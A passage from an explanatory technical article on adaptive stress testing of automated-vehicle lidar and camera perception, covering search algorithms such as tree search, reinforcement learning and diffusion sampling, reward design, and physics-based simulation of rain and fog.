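# Adaptive stress testing of lidar and camera perception under simulated weather and sensor disturbances

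## What is tested, and what is adaptive stress testing?

Adaptive stress testing (AST) is a method for finding the most likely way a system fails in a simulator. An algorithm picks a sequence of disturbances, runs the system under test through it, checks whether the system failed, and uses the result to guide its next choice. Aircraft engineers used the method first. Researchers have since applied it to the perception software of automated vehicles, which turns lidar and camera measurements into a list of nearby road users. In these tests, the disturbances are simulated rain, fog, snow and sensor noise. The software fails when it loses track of a road user, misplaces it or wrongly predicts its direction. Some experiments also count the resulting collisions as failures.

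AST depends on a disturbance model, which generates disturbances and assigns each one a probability. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that in many domains a tester can almost always reach a failure. For example, an oncoming car can swerve across the centre line too late for any software to avoid it. Engineers learn little about their software from such a crash, and more from the failure that results from the most likely sequence of events.

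### From sensor to steering

A lidar sends out short laser pulses and times the light that comes back. The light travels to the surface and back, so if it returns after time *t*, the surface is *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. A pulse returns from a surface 30 metres away after about 0.2 microseconds. The distance and beam direction together fix one point, and a full sweep produces a point cloud. The lidar used to record nuScenes, a public dataset of city driving, has 32 beams and completes 20 sweeps a second. Points are sparser at greater distances, so a nearby car may produce hundreds of them and a distant car only a handful. Droplets in rain and fog can reflect light back to the sensor, creating points in empty air, and can scatter light on its way so that a real surface produces no point.

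A camera focuses light on a grid of light-sensitive cells and records a brightness or colour for each. Its images contain much finer detail than a point cloud, but it doesn't measure distance directly, so software has to infer it.

Most systems in this field work in stages. In *How Do We Fail?*, Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022) tested a chain of three widely used programs on lidar data. The first is a neural network that detects objects. It takes one point cloud and outputs a box for each object, with a position, size, heading and confidence score. The second is a tracker, which links boxes from successive frames into a history for each object. The third predicts where each moving vehicle will go by choosing among a fixed set of candidate paths.

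The tracker in that chain comes from Weng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *3D Multi-Object Tracking*. For each object it already follows, it predicts the next box by moving the last one forward by one frame at constant velocity. It pairs these predicted boxes with the new detections by overlap or distance, and rejects pairs that are too far apart. It then corrects each paired track with a weighted average of the prediction and the detection, where the weights depend on the track's uncertainty. This predict-and-correct method is called a Kalman filter. An unpaired detection may be a new object, while an unpaired track may belong to an object that has left the scene.

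The last stage is planning. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (Conrad and Schildbach, 2024) describes a motorway planner that receives a list of objects every 50 milliseconds. The list gives each object's class, position, velocity and heading, and a prediction for the next six seconds. The planner uses it to compute a path and a speed, which a controller converts into steering, drive and braking. The planner allows for uncertainty in the predictions, but its specification otherwise lets it treat its inputs as correct and up to date, so a car missing from the list has no influence on the path. Delecki and colleagues argue on similar grounds that testing each stage separately is insufficient, because a later stage can magnify a small detection error.

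### One missed frame and several

Suppose a car is 20 metres ahead and the gap closes by 5 metres per second, or half a metre per frame at ten frames a second. In one frame, rain removes enough lidar points for the detector to miss the car. The tracker predicts a box at 19.5 metres, finds no detection to pair with it, and keeps the track anyway, so the planner still has a car to brake for. In the next frame, the detector finds the car at 19 metres, very near the predicted position, and the tracker pairs this detection with the track.

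If the misses continue, Weng and colleagues' final model keeps the unmatched track for two frames and then deletes it. The tracker's output no longer contains the car, even though the car is still there and the gap to it is still closing. When detections resume, the tracker treats the car as a new object. It waits for matches in a set number of further frames before creating a track, and it starts that track with a velocity of zero.

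Trackers for three-dimensional data usually count missed frames in this way, according to *Immortal Tracker* (2021), but the permitted count varies widely. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) uses a recommended setting for camera tracking at 30 frames a second, under which a track survives 60 missed frames, or two seconds. An attacker who only erases detection boxes would have to succeed in at least 98 per cent of frames to remove an object from that tracker. The same rainfall could therefore cause one tracker to lose an object that another keeps, purely because their limits on missed frames differ.

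An incorrect bounding box can do more harm than a missing one. Jia and colleagues shifted a box slightly to one side, so that it still matched its track but gave the track a false sideways velocity. This took two or three frames on average, and sometimes only one. Delecki and colleagues' search found a lidar case in which losing 15 points in a single frame almost reversed a car's detected heading, and therefore its predicted direction of travel. The tracker may have contributed, because Weng and colleagues' program rotates a track by 180 degrees to align it with the detection when their headings differ by more than 90 degrees. This corrects the track if its heading was wrong, but spreads the error if the detection was wrong.

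### Recorded replay and closed loop

Delecki and colleagues tested perception software on recordings of real traffic, using 123 nuScenes scenes of 20 seconds each, all from clear weather. Their program steps through a scene, adds simulated rain to each recorded point cloud and passes the result to the software. Recorded replay of this kind keeps the traffic and the underlying sensor data real, but the car follows its original route whatever the software outputs, so a lost track does not make it brake late or crash. Failure therefore has to mean an error in the software's estimate. They counted a lost track, a position error above 2 metres, or a predicted end point more than 15 metres from the true one as a failure, and left manufacturers and policy makers to set the thresholds for practice.

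In a closed loop, the vehicle acts on what it perceives, and its action changes the next measurement. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, simulated a small aircraft that steers along a taxiway using one camera image per second. If a disturbed image leads to a wrong rudder command, the aircraft drifts, and the next image shows the taxiway from a different place. The controller may then recover, or the error may grow. The experiment defined failure by the aircraft's simulated position, as a distance of more than 10 metres from the centre line. Julian and colleagues conclude that a guarantee about individual images, such as that small pixel changes alter the output only slightly, does not establish whether the aircraft stays on the taxiway. Closed-loop testing requires the simulator to generate images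 for positions where no real image was taken, and the quality of the test depends on the quality of those images.

### Neighbouring methods

Random sampling, also called the Monte Carlo method, draws disturbances from the disturbance model without guidance and counts the failures. The share of runs that fail is a direct estimate of the failure probability, and an AST search does not provide such an estimate. But if one run in a million fails, a tester needs about a million runs to see one failure. AST concentrates its runs on disturbance sequences that have looked promising so far, and experimenters compare its performance with random sampling as a baseline.

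A single-frame adversarial attack starts from one image or point cloud and looks for a small change that makes a detector miss or mislabel an object. Such attacks often exploit the internals of the neural network, whereas adaptive stress testing treats the system as a black box and needs only its inputs and outputs. Delecki and colleagues mainly object that the attacks ignore tracking and prediction, which depend on a history of detections. A small change can also be very improbable as weather. An attack may delete exactly the few points a detection depends on, while rain removes points regardless of their importance.

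Falsification is the search for any violation of a requirement, however unlikely. Many falsification programs minimise a robustness score, which measures how far a run stays from a violation, such as the smallest gap between a car and a pedestrian. Lee and colleagues describe adaptive stress testing (AST) as solving a slightly different problem, because it looks for the most probable failure under a given disturbance model. On the same simulator, a falsifier might find a violent crash after a burst of extreme noise, while AST might find a slight collision after several seconds of ordinary noise.

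*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) separates three tasks: falsification, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. AST performs the second. According to *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023), estimating the probability of failure can also accomplish the other two tasks, because the estimated distribution of failures includes individual failures and shows which is most likely. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) groups AST with falsification and objects that such searches tend to converge on a single failure and leave the rest unexplored. None of these searches can prove that a system is free of failures. Formal verification can prove this for a mathematical model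 of the system, but it has difficulty with large and complex systems.

### From aircraft to lidar

Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced the method in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015). They tested a prototype of ACAS X, a system that instructs pilots when aircraft approach one another, and searched for near mid-air collisions. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines this event as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The simulator combined models of sensors, aircraft and pilots. The search controlled the simulator by choosing the seeds of its random number generators, without access to its internal state. It found more near mid-air collisions than direct random search did, and the ones it found were more probable. The US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing ACAS X at the time,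 and the development team received the results. In their 2018 article, Lee and colleagues added a comparative version that searches for encounters where a new system fails but an older one does not.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to driving. A simulated car approaches a pedestrian crossing, and at every time step the search sets six numbers for each pedestrian: two components of acceleration and four errors in the car's measurements of position and velocity. The simulation represents perception only as noise on these measurements and includes no point clouds or images. Koren and colleagues knew that the driving model ignored pedestrians who had not yet stepped into the road, and the search produced collisions through this weakness.

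Julian and colleagues applied disturbances to the image itself. Their taxiway images had only 128 pixels, but that was still too many for a search to set individually at every step. A separate verification tool therefore computed the most harmful change within a limit on each pixel, and the search chose only the limit and the direction of the steering error. Their disturbance model gives smaller limits a higher probability, a convenient assumption that is not based on measurements of dirt, glare or rain.

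Delecki and colleagues then added lidar and a physics-based weather model. Their version, Perception AST, tries to drive the estimated state to failure, whereas earlier work tried to drive the true state of an aircraft or car to failure.

### Functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), gives car makers a vocabulary for systems that work as built but still behave dangerously, such as a lidar that fails to detect a car hidden by rain. The standard leaves broken hardware and software faults to an older one, ISO 26262, and excludes cybersecurity threats, such as a sticker that an attacker designs to fool a camera.

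ISO (2022) defines a functional insufficiency as either an insufficiency of specification, such as an overlooked road sign, or a performance insufficiency, which is a limit of technical capability such as a sensor's range. A triggering condition is a specific condition of a scenario that initiates a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour or to an inability to deal with foreseeable misuse by the driver. It may also consist of several conditions that build up gradually, which suits failures that develop over many frames.

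The two concepts belong to a causal chain, which Conrad and Schildbach illustrate with a cruise control whose radar has too narrow a view for bends. On a straight road, the narrow view has no effect. On a bend with a slower car ahead, the triggering condition activates the radar's insufficiency, and the radar detects the car late. ISO calls this faulty result of one component an output insufficiency. The vehicle then brakes late. This is hazardous behaviour by the whole vehicle, and it creates a hazard, a potential source of harm. Harm occurs only if the hazard can injure someone in that situation and nobody gains sufficient control in time.

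For an object detector, *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) treats a missed object as the output error. The triggering condition includes the object itself and anything else that contributed, such as bad weather or an unusual appearance, so "rain" alone would be incomplete. In *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023) examined how weather could cause failures in a robot that uses four lidars to brake for obstacles. Heavy snow, with visibility below 500 metres and more than 5 millimetres of precipitation an hour, might cut the lidars' range so far that the robot hits an obstacle. The lidars might also detect heavy fog, with visibility below 200 metres, as objects and set off needless emergency braking. These scenarios come from a qualitative analysis, a step that precedes testing.

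*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) shows that the standard's definitions are circular, because they explain hazardous behaviour through functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions, which are themselves defined using hazardous behaviour. In practice, someone must first decide which vehicle behaviour counts as hazardous. ISO uses the term "potential triggering condition" when nobody has yet established that a condition can initiate the reaction. Simulated rain that makes a tracker lose a car in a replayed recording is a potential triggering condition, because the vehicle that carried the sensors cannot react during replay.

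## How does the search for a likely failure work?

Adaptive stress testing treats a failure sequence as a series of decisions. At each time step, the search algorithm, called a solver, picks a disturbance and receives a score. The tester designs the score so that the most likely series of disturbances that ends in a failure has the highest total.

### A decision problem with four functions

Mathematically, this problem is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the next state, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so in a lidar test the state must include both the latest point cloud and the tracker's memory, such as its count of missed frames.

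Delecki and colleagues connect the solver to the perception software through four functions:

- Initialise returns the recording and the software to the start of the scene.
- Step draws a disturbance, applies it to the next point cloud, runs the software on the result and returns the likelihood of the disturbance.
- IsTerminal is true when the scene has reached its end.
- IsFailure is true when the software has lost a track or made another error that counts as a failure.

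None of the four exposes the software's code, so a tester can swap in another tracker without changing the solver.

### The reward

The reward for a step takes one of three values:

- 0 if the system has failed, which ends the run;
- log *p*(*a*) if the run is still going, where *p*(*a*) is the probability of the disturbance *a*;
- −*α*, a large penalty, if the run has ended without a failure.

A solver maximises the sum of the rewards in a run, whereas the tester wants to maximise a product of probabilities. The logarithm links the two, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. In a run that fails after *T* disturbances, the rewards add up to

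log *p*(*a*₁) + log *p*(*a*₂) + … + log *p*(*a*_T) = log [*p*(*a*₁) × *p*(*a*₂) × … × *p*(*a*_T)].

A larger number has a larger logarithm, so the failing run with the highest total reward is also the one with the highest joint probability.

The product on the right is the joint probability only if the disturbances at different steps are independent. Delecki and colleagues assume this, as do Julian and colleagues. Lee and colleagues let the distribution of a disturbance depend on the current state of the simulator, but otherwise make the same assumption. It is reasonable for electronic noise but wrong for dirt on the lidar's window, since dirt that blocks ten beams in one sweep will probably block them in the next. The second loss should then barely lower the reward, but it lowers it by the full amount. In Lee and colleagues' version, a tester could correct this by making the dirt part of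 the simulator's state.

The penalty *α* must be larger than anything the solver could gain by avoiding failure. If the most likely failure has a log-likelihood of −150 and an uneventful run has −20, then with *α* below 130 the uneventful run scores higher and the solver learns not to disturb the system. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, searched for collisions involving a self-driving truck. Their solver caused one in 96 per cent of training runs with *α* at 10,000 and in 45 per cent with *α* at 500, although the rate did not rise steadily between those values.

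A constant penalty does not guide the solver toward failures. In *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) explain that the log-likelihood can even steer the solver away from them, because a mature system fails only after unlikely disturbances, each of which lowers the reward before the failure occurs. Many testers therefore make the penalty grow with the distance from failure, as −*α* − *β* × distance. Julian and colleagues use the distance at the end of the run. Warner and colleagues use the smallest distance at any time, so a run in which a truck nearly hits a car and then pulls away still receives a smaller penalty for the near miss. Delecki and colleagues' lidar reward has no distance term, so a run in which the tracker almost lost a car receives the same penalty as one in which nothing happened.

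Testers can also add domain knowledge to the reward. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) did this in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* because the plain reward tended to produce unavoidable collisions, and the same types repeatedly.

Some experiments replace log *p*(*a*) itself. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* recommends a term proportional to it, but Koren and colleagues used −log(1 + *M*) in their crosswalk tests, where *M* is the Mahalanobis distance. For a single measurement, *M* is the number of standard deviations between a disturbance and its average. This substitution can reverse the ranking of two sequences. If the noise is normally distributed, an error of *M* standard deviations lowers the log-likelihood by *M*²/2. One error of 4 standard deviations lowers it by 8, and four errors of 1 standard deviation lower it by 2 in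 total, so the four small errors are about 400 times as likely. Under −log(1 + *M*), the penalty is 1.6 for the single large error and 2.8 for the four small ones, so the solver would pick the less likely sequence.

Discounting has a similar effect. Many learning algorithms multiply a reward by a factor slightly below 1 for each step it is delayed. Lee and colleagues set the factor to 1, so all steps count equally. Koren and Kochenderfer used 0.99 in tests of up to 100 steps. At that rate, a disturbance at the hundredth step has about 37 per cent of the weight of the same disturbance at the first.

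### Seeds and direct disturbances

The solver's action can be the disturbance itself. Warner and colleagues' solver outputs an error in the measured position of the nearest vehicle, and Julian and colleagues' solver outputs one number that limits the change to each pixel.

The alternative is a random seed, the integer that starts a pseudorandom number generator. The same seed always produces the same numbers, so it always removes the same points from a given sweep. Lee and colleagues introduced seeds because they received the aircraft collision-avoidance system as a compiled program with a hidden state, which a solver cannot save or restore. The solver instead keeps the list of seeds it has used, and returns to an earlier moment by restarting the simulator and replaying the seeds up to that point. This works only if every random process in the simulator uses the generator that the solver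 controls.

Seeds also keep the search manageable when a disturbance affects many lidar points. Delecki and colleagues modified their weather simulation to accept a seed and return the log-likelihood of the disturbance it drew. The seed is a single integer that determines the disturbance to every point in a sweep, so the solver doesn't have to handle each point separately.

The drawback is that neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances. If seed 4,127 almost makes the tracker lose a car, seed 4,128 is no more likely than any other seed to cause a failure. The solver cannot make small changes to a good disturbance, so it has to draw new ones from the disturbance model until it finds a better one.

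### An example with 60 lidar points

Suppose a car ahead produces 60 lidar points in every sweep, and rain removes each point independently with probability 0.1. The numbers are invented, but Delecki and colleagues used the same formula and the same probability in a test on a single car. If *n* particular points disappear and the other 60 − *n* remain, the probability of the sweep is 0.1ⁿ × 0.9⁶⁰⁻ⁿ. The natural logarithm of this is

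60 ln 0.9 + *n* ln(0.1/0.9) = −6.3 − 2.2*n*.

A sweep with no losses has a log-likelihood of −6.3, and each dropped point lowers it by 2.2. Over three sweeps, this gives:

| Points dropped in sweeps 1, 2 and 3 | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | −19.0 |
| 10, 0, 0 | −40.9 |
| 10, 10, 10 | −84.9 |
| 30, 0, 0 | −84.9 |

Dropping ten points once is about 10¹⁹ times as likely as dropping ten points in each of the three sweeps. If both sequences make the tracker lose the car, the solver should return the first. The last two rows have equal scores because the score depends only on the total number of dropped points, but their effects may differ a great deal. Thirty missing points in one sweep might cause a single missed detection, after which most trackers can keep the track, while ten in each of three sweeps might cause three misses in a row and the loss of the track.

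The reward also favours early failures. A run ends when the system fails, and each further sweep lowers the score by at least 6.3, even if no lidar points disappear. A run that loses 13 points in the first sweep and fails there scores −34.9, which is higher than the −40.9 for a run that loses no points in two sweeps and then fails in the third after losing ten.

Each score is for an exact set of points, so the scores do not show how often a given number of points disappears. The disturbance model removes six points per sweep on average. It removes exactly ten in about 3.9 per cent of sweeps and none in 0.18 per cent. If the ten lost points can be any ten, three sweeps with ten losses each are about 470 times as common as one sweep with ten losses followed by two with none, which is the opposite of the ranking in the table. Maximising the log-likelihood favours failures with as few lost points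 as possible. In Delecki and colleagues' test on one car, the most likely failure was the one with the fewest points removed.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) stores the results of its runs in a tree. The root is the start of the scene, each branch is a seed that the solver has tried, and each node stands for the seeds that lead to it. For every branch the solver records the number of tries, *n*, and the average total reward from that point to the end of the run, *Q*. Lee and colleagues' version repeats these steps:

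1. At the current node, the solver decides whether to try a new seed. It does so if the number of seeds already tried there is below *kN*ʷ, where *N* is the number of visits to the node and the tester chooses *k* and *w*. This rule is progressive widening. Without it, the solver could draw a new seed on every visit and never learn how good any of them is. Koren and Kochenderfer set both *k* and *w* to 0.5, which allows about 5 seeds after 100 visits and 50 after 10,000.
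2. If the solver does not add a seed, it follows the existing one with the highest value of *Q* + *c*√(ln *N*/*n*). The second term is a bonus for seeds with few tries, and the tester sets its size through *c*. The solver repeats steps 1 and 2 at each node it reaches.
3. When the run leaves the known part of the tree, the solver adds a node for the new sequence of seeds.
4. From there it picks seeds at random until the run ends. This part, the rollout, is the same as random sampling from the disturbance model.
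5. The solver adds up the rewards and updates the averages along the path.

For example, suppose a node has 100 visits and *c* is 10. One seed has an average of −90 after 60 tries, and another has −95 after 5 tries. Adding their bonuses of 2.8 and 9.6 gives scores of −87.2 and −85.4. The solver picks the second seed despite its lower average, because five tries give only a rough estimate of its true value.

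Since *Q* is an average and the penalty for a run without failure is large, *Q* mostly reflects how often runs through a branch end in failure. Likelihood matters mainly when comparing branches that fail about equally often. The best run may also have occurred during a rollout, and the tree does not store rollout seeds. Lee and colleagues therefore save the best sequence separately and return it at the end. Anyone with the simulator can replay its seeds to reproduce the failure.

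MCTS with progressive widening converges on the best sequence as the number of iterations grows without limit, but Delecki and colleagues allowed at most 2,000 per scene. Each iteration simulates the scene from its beginning, so computing time is roughly the number of iterations times the length of a run. Julian and colleagues reduced this time by computing a set of rollouts in advance and interpolating between their values.

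### Deep Q-learning and soft actor-critic

A tree holds no information about states the search has not visited. Julian and colleagues also tried deep Q-learning, which trains a neural network to estimate *Q* for any state and action. If the network learns that a certain disturbance is effective when the aircraft is 3 metres from the centre line, its estimate for 3.1 metres changes too.

Training updates the network's estimate of a disturbance's value. Suppose the network values a disturbance at −90. The simulator applies it and returns a reward of −3, and the network values the best disturbance in the next state at −80. The new estimate is −3 − 80 = −83, so training moves the value from −90 towards −83. The solver stores its past steps and trains on them repeatedly.

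The solver chooses an action by comparing its estimates for all available disturbances, so the list of disturbances must be short. Julian and colleagues gave it a set of evenly spaced pixel limits. Seeds would work poorly here because the network could not apply what it learned about one seed to another.

Soft actor-critic does not need a list. It trains two kinds of network, an actor and a critic. The actor takes the state and outputs a probability distribution over disturbances, from which the solver draws one. The critic estimates the total reward that will follow a disturbance in a given state. The solver stores every step in a buffer, trains the critic on random samples from it, and adjusts the actor to make disturbances with high estimated rewards more likely. Because the solver can still learn from old steps after the actor has changed, it needs fewer simulations.

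The "soft" in soft actor-critic refers to an entropy term added to the objective. Entropy measures how widely the actor spreads its choices. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, write the objective as the expected sum of the reward and the actor's entropy, with the entropy multiplied by a factor called the temperature. The entropy term keeps the actor from settling on one disturbance before it has tried others.

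The entropy term also changes the target of the search. If the temperature is 1 and the penalty for runs without failure is very large, the ideal actor produces each failure sequence in proportion to its probability under the disturbance model, rather than always repeating the most likely one. Trained actors can fall well short of this ideal. Warner and colleagues used soft actor-critic on their truck and found that the failures tended to follow a similar pattern.

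Both methods need to read the state, which a black-box simulator may hide. Two situations that look identical from outside can then require different disturbances. For example, two trackers may output the same box but have missed different numbers of frames. MCTS avoids this problem by replaying seeds. Sitorus and colleagues instead gave the solver a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next. They trained it with proximal policy optimisation, which limits how much the policy can change in one update. They tested a ship's collision-avoidance software, with the solver steering the other ships.

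### Sampling failures with a diffusion model

The main recent alternative is to generate many failure sequences instead of searching for a single best one. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) aim to generate each sequence about as often as it would occur among all failures under the disturbance model.

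One method uses a diffusion model, the type of neural network behind many image generators. Training adds random noise to known disturbance sequences in small steps until only noise remains, and teaches the network to reverse each step. The trained network can then turn fresh noise into a new sequence that resembles its training data. It also takes a target robustness as an input, so the tester can request sequences that bring the system within a chosen distance of failure.

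Real failures are too rare to fill a training set, so the method approaches them in rounds:

1. The first round draws complete disturbance sequences from the disturbance model, runs the simulator on each and trains the network on all of them.
2. The algorithm ranks the sequences by robustness and sets a threshold that the worst 30 or 50 per cent fall below.
3. The network generates new sequences, with targets spread evenly between the threshold and failure, and the simulator measures how close each one really comes.
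4. The algorithm lowers the threshold, keeps all sequences from any round that fall below the previous one, and retrains the network on them. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the threshold reaches failure.

Targets between the threshold and failure matter in the early rounds. The network has very few examples near failure then, so targeting failure directly would give poor results.

Unlike the solvers above, this method works on a whole sequence at once. In a test at a road junction, each sequence had 96 numbers, which were the errors in another car's position and velocity over 24 time steps. Sequences in the largest test had 1,200 numbers. Each experiment used 50,000 to 100,000 simulations. The algorithm draws from the disturbance model only in the first round and never calculates the probability of a sequence, so the accuracy of the proportions in the final samples depends on how well the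 network preserves them from round to round.

That method assumes a fixed starting situation. Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, added the initial positions and velocities of the two cars as an input, so that one trained network can generate failures for many starting situations. They trained a separate network for each of the four roads the other car could arrive from. Such methods are attractive because random sampling rarely finds a collision. For one of the roads, 707 million randomly sampled simulations produced 1,028 collisions.

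In *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)*, Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the number of computationally intensive simulations. Their diffusion model generates a scenario together with the system's behaviour in it, so it can propose tests without running the real system. A second model, the score, estimates how close each proposal is to failure. The method multiplies the probability of each proposal by exp(*βS*), where *S* is the score and *β* sets the strength of the adjustment, so it produces high-scoring proposals more often. The resulting distribution is the closest to the original among all those with the same average score. The method runs the real simulator only to train the score. It can tolerate some inaccuracy in the diffusion model, which only proposes tests, but a score that ranks safe runs above failures would direct the search towards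 safe scenarios. Khandait and colleagues tested the method on standard control benchmarks and a truck with a trailer, but not on perception software.

### One path, a policy or a distribution

The methods differ in what they require of a simulator and in what the tester has at the end.

| Method | Needs | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo tree search | Runs that repeat exactly; the log-likelihood of each step | The best failure sequence found |
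| Deep Q-learning | A readable state; a short list of disturbances; the log-likelihood of each step | A policy that picks the highest-valued disturbance in each state |
| Soft actor-critic | A readable state, or a network with memory; the log-likelihood of each step | A policy that draws disturbances at random from a learned distribution |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | A disturbance model to draw from; a graded measure of closeness to failure; thousands of runs per round | A generator of varied failure sequences |

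A single sequence is the easiest result to inspect because an engineer can replay it and see in which frame the tracker lost the car. But it applies to only one scene, so the search has to be run again for each new scene.

A policy reacts to the state, so the tester can reuse it. Warner and colleagues trained theirs on a car cutting in front of the truck, and it also caused collisions when the car cut in 5 metres nearer or farther away. Sitorus and colleagues reused a trained policy on another version of the collision-avoidance software. Testers can therefore use policies to compare software releases, although a policy trained on the old release may miss weaknesses that exist only in the new one.

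A generator shows whether a system fails in several different ways and which way is most common. The tester still has to simulate every sequence the generator produces, because some do not cause a failure.

Some of these methods suit perception software better than others. A lost track is a yes-or-no event, so a diffusion method would need a graded measure instead, such as the position error or the number of consecutive missed frames. A point cloud also contains far more numbers than the 1,200 in the largest diffusion test. Searching over seeds avoids both problems, which helps explain why Delecki and colleagues' lidar work used tree search.

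### Slow simulators

All these methods need thousands of runs, and a simulator that renders camera images or traces laser beams may be too slow for that. To explore more efficiently, Koren and Kochenderfer adapted Go-Explore, an algorithm that had set records on a video game with extremely rare rewards. It keeps a pool of promising intermediate points and explores from one of them instead of starting every run from the beginning.

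Each point in the pool, or cell, stands for a time step and a rounded version of the latest disturbance. For each cell, the solver stores the full list of disturbances that led there and replays it to return. If it later reaches the same cell with a better score or by a shorter route, it replaces the old list. It selects cells at random, favouring those with high estimated values and those it has rarely visited. This definition requires no access to the simulator's state, but two runs with quite different traffic situations can share a cell if their latest disturbances are similar.

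Koren and Kochenderfer turned off the distance term to make the search hard. A deep learning solver then found no collisions in tests of 50 steps. In tests of 100 steps, MCTS found none, but Go-Explore still found some. Go-Explore's first failures were not especially likely, so a second phase uses the backward algorithm to improve them.

The backward algorithm trains a policy by working backward from the end of a known failure sequence. Training begins a few steps before the failure, where few decisions remain. Once the policy can cause the failure from there, the starting point moves to an earlier step, and this repeats until the policy can cause the failure from the first step. The policy can depart from the original sequence at any point, so it may find a more likely sequence of steps that leads to the same failure.

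Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, used the backward algorithm to adapt failure sequences from a fast, low-fidelity simulator to a slow, high-fidelity one. Training started 10 steps before the end of the sequence and moved back 4 steps each time it found a failure. Some failures exist only because the low-fidelity simulator is inaccurate. If the starting point moved back five times in a row without a failure, the algorithm discarded the sequence. This removes many false failures early, while the training runs are still short.

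In their lidar test, the low-fidelity simulator added noise directly to a pedestrian's position and velocity. The high-fidelity one simulated 30 lidar beams and built a map of occupied space from them, and the solver controlled the pedestrian's acceleration and an error in the measured distances. Adaptive stress testing needed 135,000 steps to find a collision when it ran only in the high-fidelity simulator. When it started from a failure found with 100,000 low-fidelity steps, it needed 6,330 high-fidelity steps. In another test, where the two simulators differed only in the length of a time step, the two-stage search took slightly more steps in total than the direct search. The method therefore saves time only if the low-fidelity simulator is much faster. It also works best if the high-fidelity simulator can save and restore its state, since otherwise each training run has to replay the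 sequence up to its starting point.

Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer also connected the method to DriveSim, NVIDIA's commercial driving simulator, and found a collision in 4,060 steps, which took 10 hours. The system they tested was still a simple driving rule without perception software. They acknowledge that such a search can miss failures that have no counterpart in the low-fidelity simulator. This is a serious gap for perception, because a simulator that adds noise to positions cannot reproduce a detector that reports a car's heading backwards after losing a few particular lidar points.

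## How are fog, rain, snow and sensor faults added to lidar and camera data?

Warner and colleagues added noise to the perceived position of another vehicle, which bypasses the sensors. Testing a detector requires adding the disturbance to the point cloud or image. Most models start with a recording from clear weather and calculate how rain, fog, snow or a damaged sensor would have changed each point or pixel. The vehicles' positions don't change, so the original labels remain correct and a tester can still use them to measure the tracker's error.

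### How much laser light comes back

Rain and fog scatter and absorb a fixed share of a light beam's power in every metre. If the extinction coefficient is *α* per metre, a share exp(−*αR*) of the power survives a distance of *R* metres. This relation is the Beer–Lambert law. A lidar pulse covers the distance twice, so the surviving share is exp(−2*αR*). The reflected light also spreads out on its way back, which adds a factor of 1/*R*². A surface with reflectivity *ρ* therefore returns a power proportional to

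*ρ* exp(−2*αR*) / *R*².

Kilic, Hegde and colleagues (2021) built a weather simulator on this formula in *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)*. They checked their extinction coefficients for rain against an older formula, *α* = 1.45 × *r*⁰·⁶⁴ decibels per kilometre, where *r* is the rain rate in millimetres per hour. Delecki and colleagues used LISA to simulate rain in their lidar tests.

In rain of 30 millimetres an hour, the formula gives a loss of about 12.8 decibels per kilometre. A pulse travels 0.1 kilometres to a car 50 metres ahead and back, so it loses about 1.28 decibels and keeps about 75 per cent of the power it would have had in clear air. The formula agrees with measured coefficients to within 25 per cent, so the true share could be from 69 to 80 per cent. In fog with *α* = 0.06 per metre, which corresponds to a visibility of about 50 metres, the share over the same distance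 is exp(−6), or about 0.25 per cent.

Whether the lidar still reports a point depends on the weakest signal it can detect. Kilic and colleagues take this threshold from the sensor's data sheet. They assume that a surface with a reflectivity of 0.9 is only just detectable in clear air at the maximum range, which is 120 metres for the lidar in their main simulation. With that threshold, the formula gives these detection ranges:

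| Surface | Clear air | Rain, 30 mm/h | Fog, *α* = 0.06 per metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflectivity 0.9 | 120 m | 92 m | 26 m |
| Reflectivity 0.1 | 40 m | 36 m | 16 m |

At 50 metres, the lidar misses surfaces with a reflectivity below 0.16 even in clear air, and the heavy rain raises this limit only to 0.21. Attenuation by the rain therefore removes only those points on a car at that distance that were already close to the limit, while the fog removes all of the car's points.

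### Rain in LISA

Attenuation is an average effect of all the drops in the beam, but a single large drop near the sensor can also reflect enough light to produce a false point. LISA calculates the average effect of all drops and individually places only those at least 50 micrometres in diameter.

The average effect depends on how many drops of each size the air contains and how much light each size removes:

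*α* = (π/4) ∫ *D*² *Q*(*D*) *N*(*D*) d*D*.

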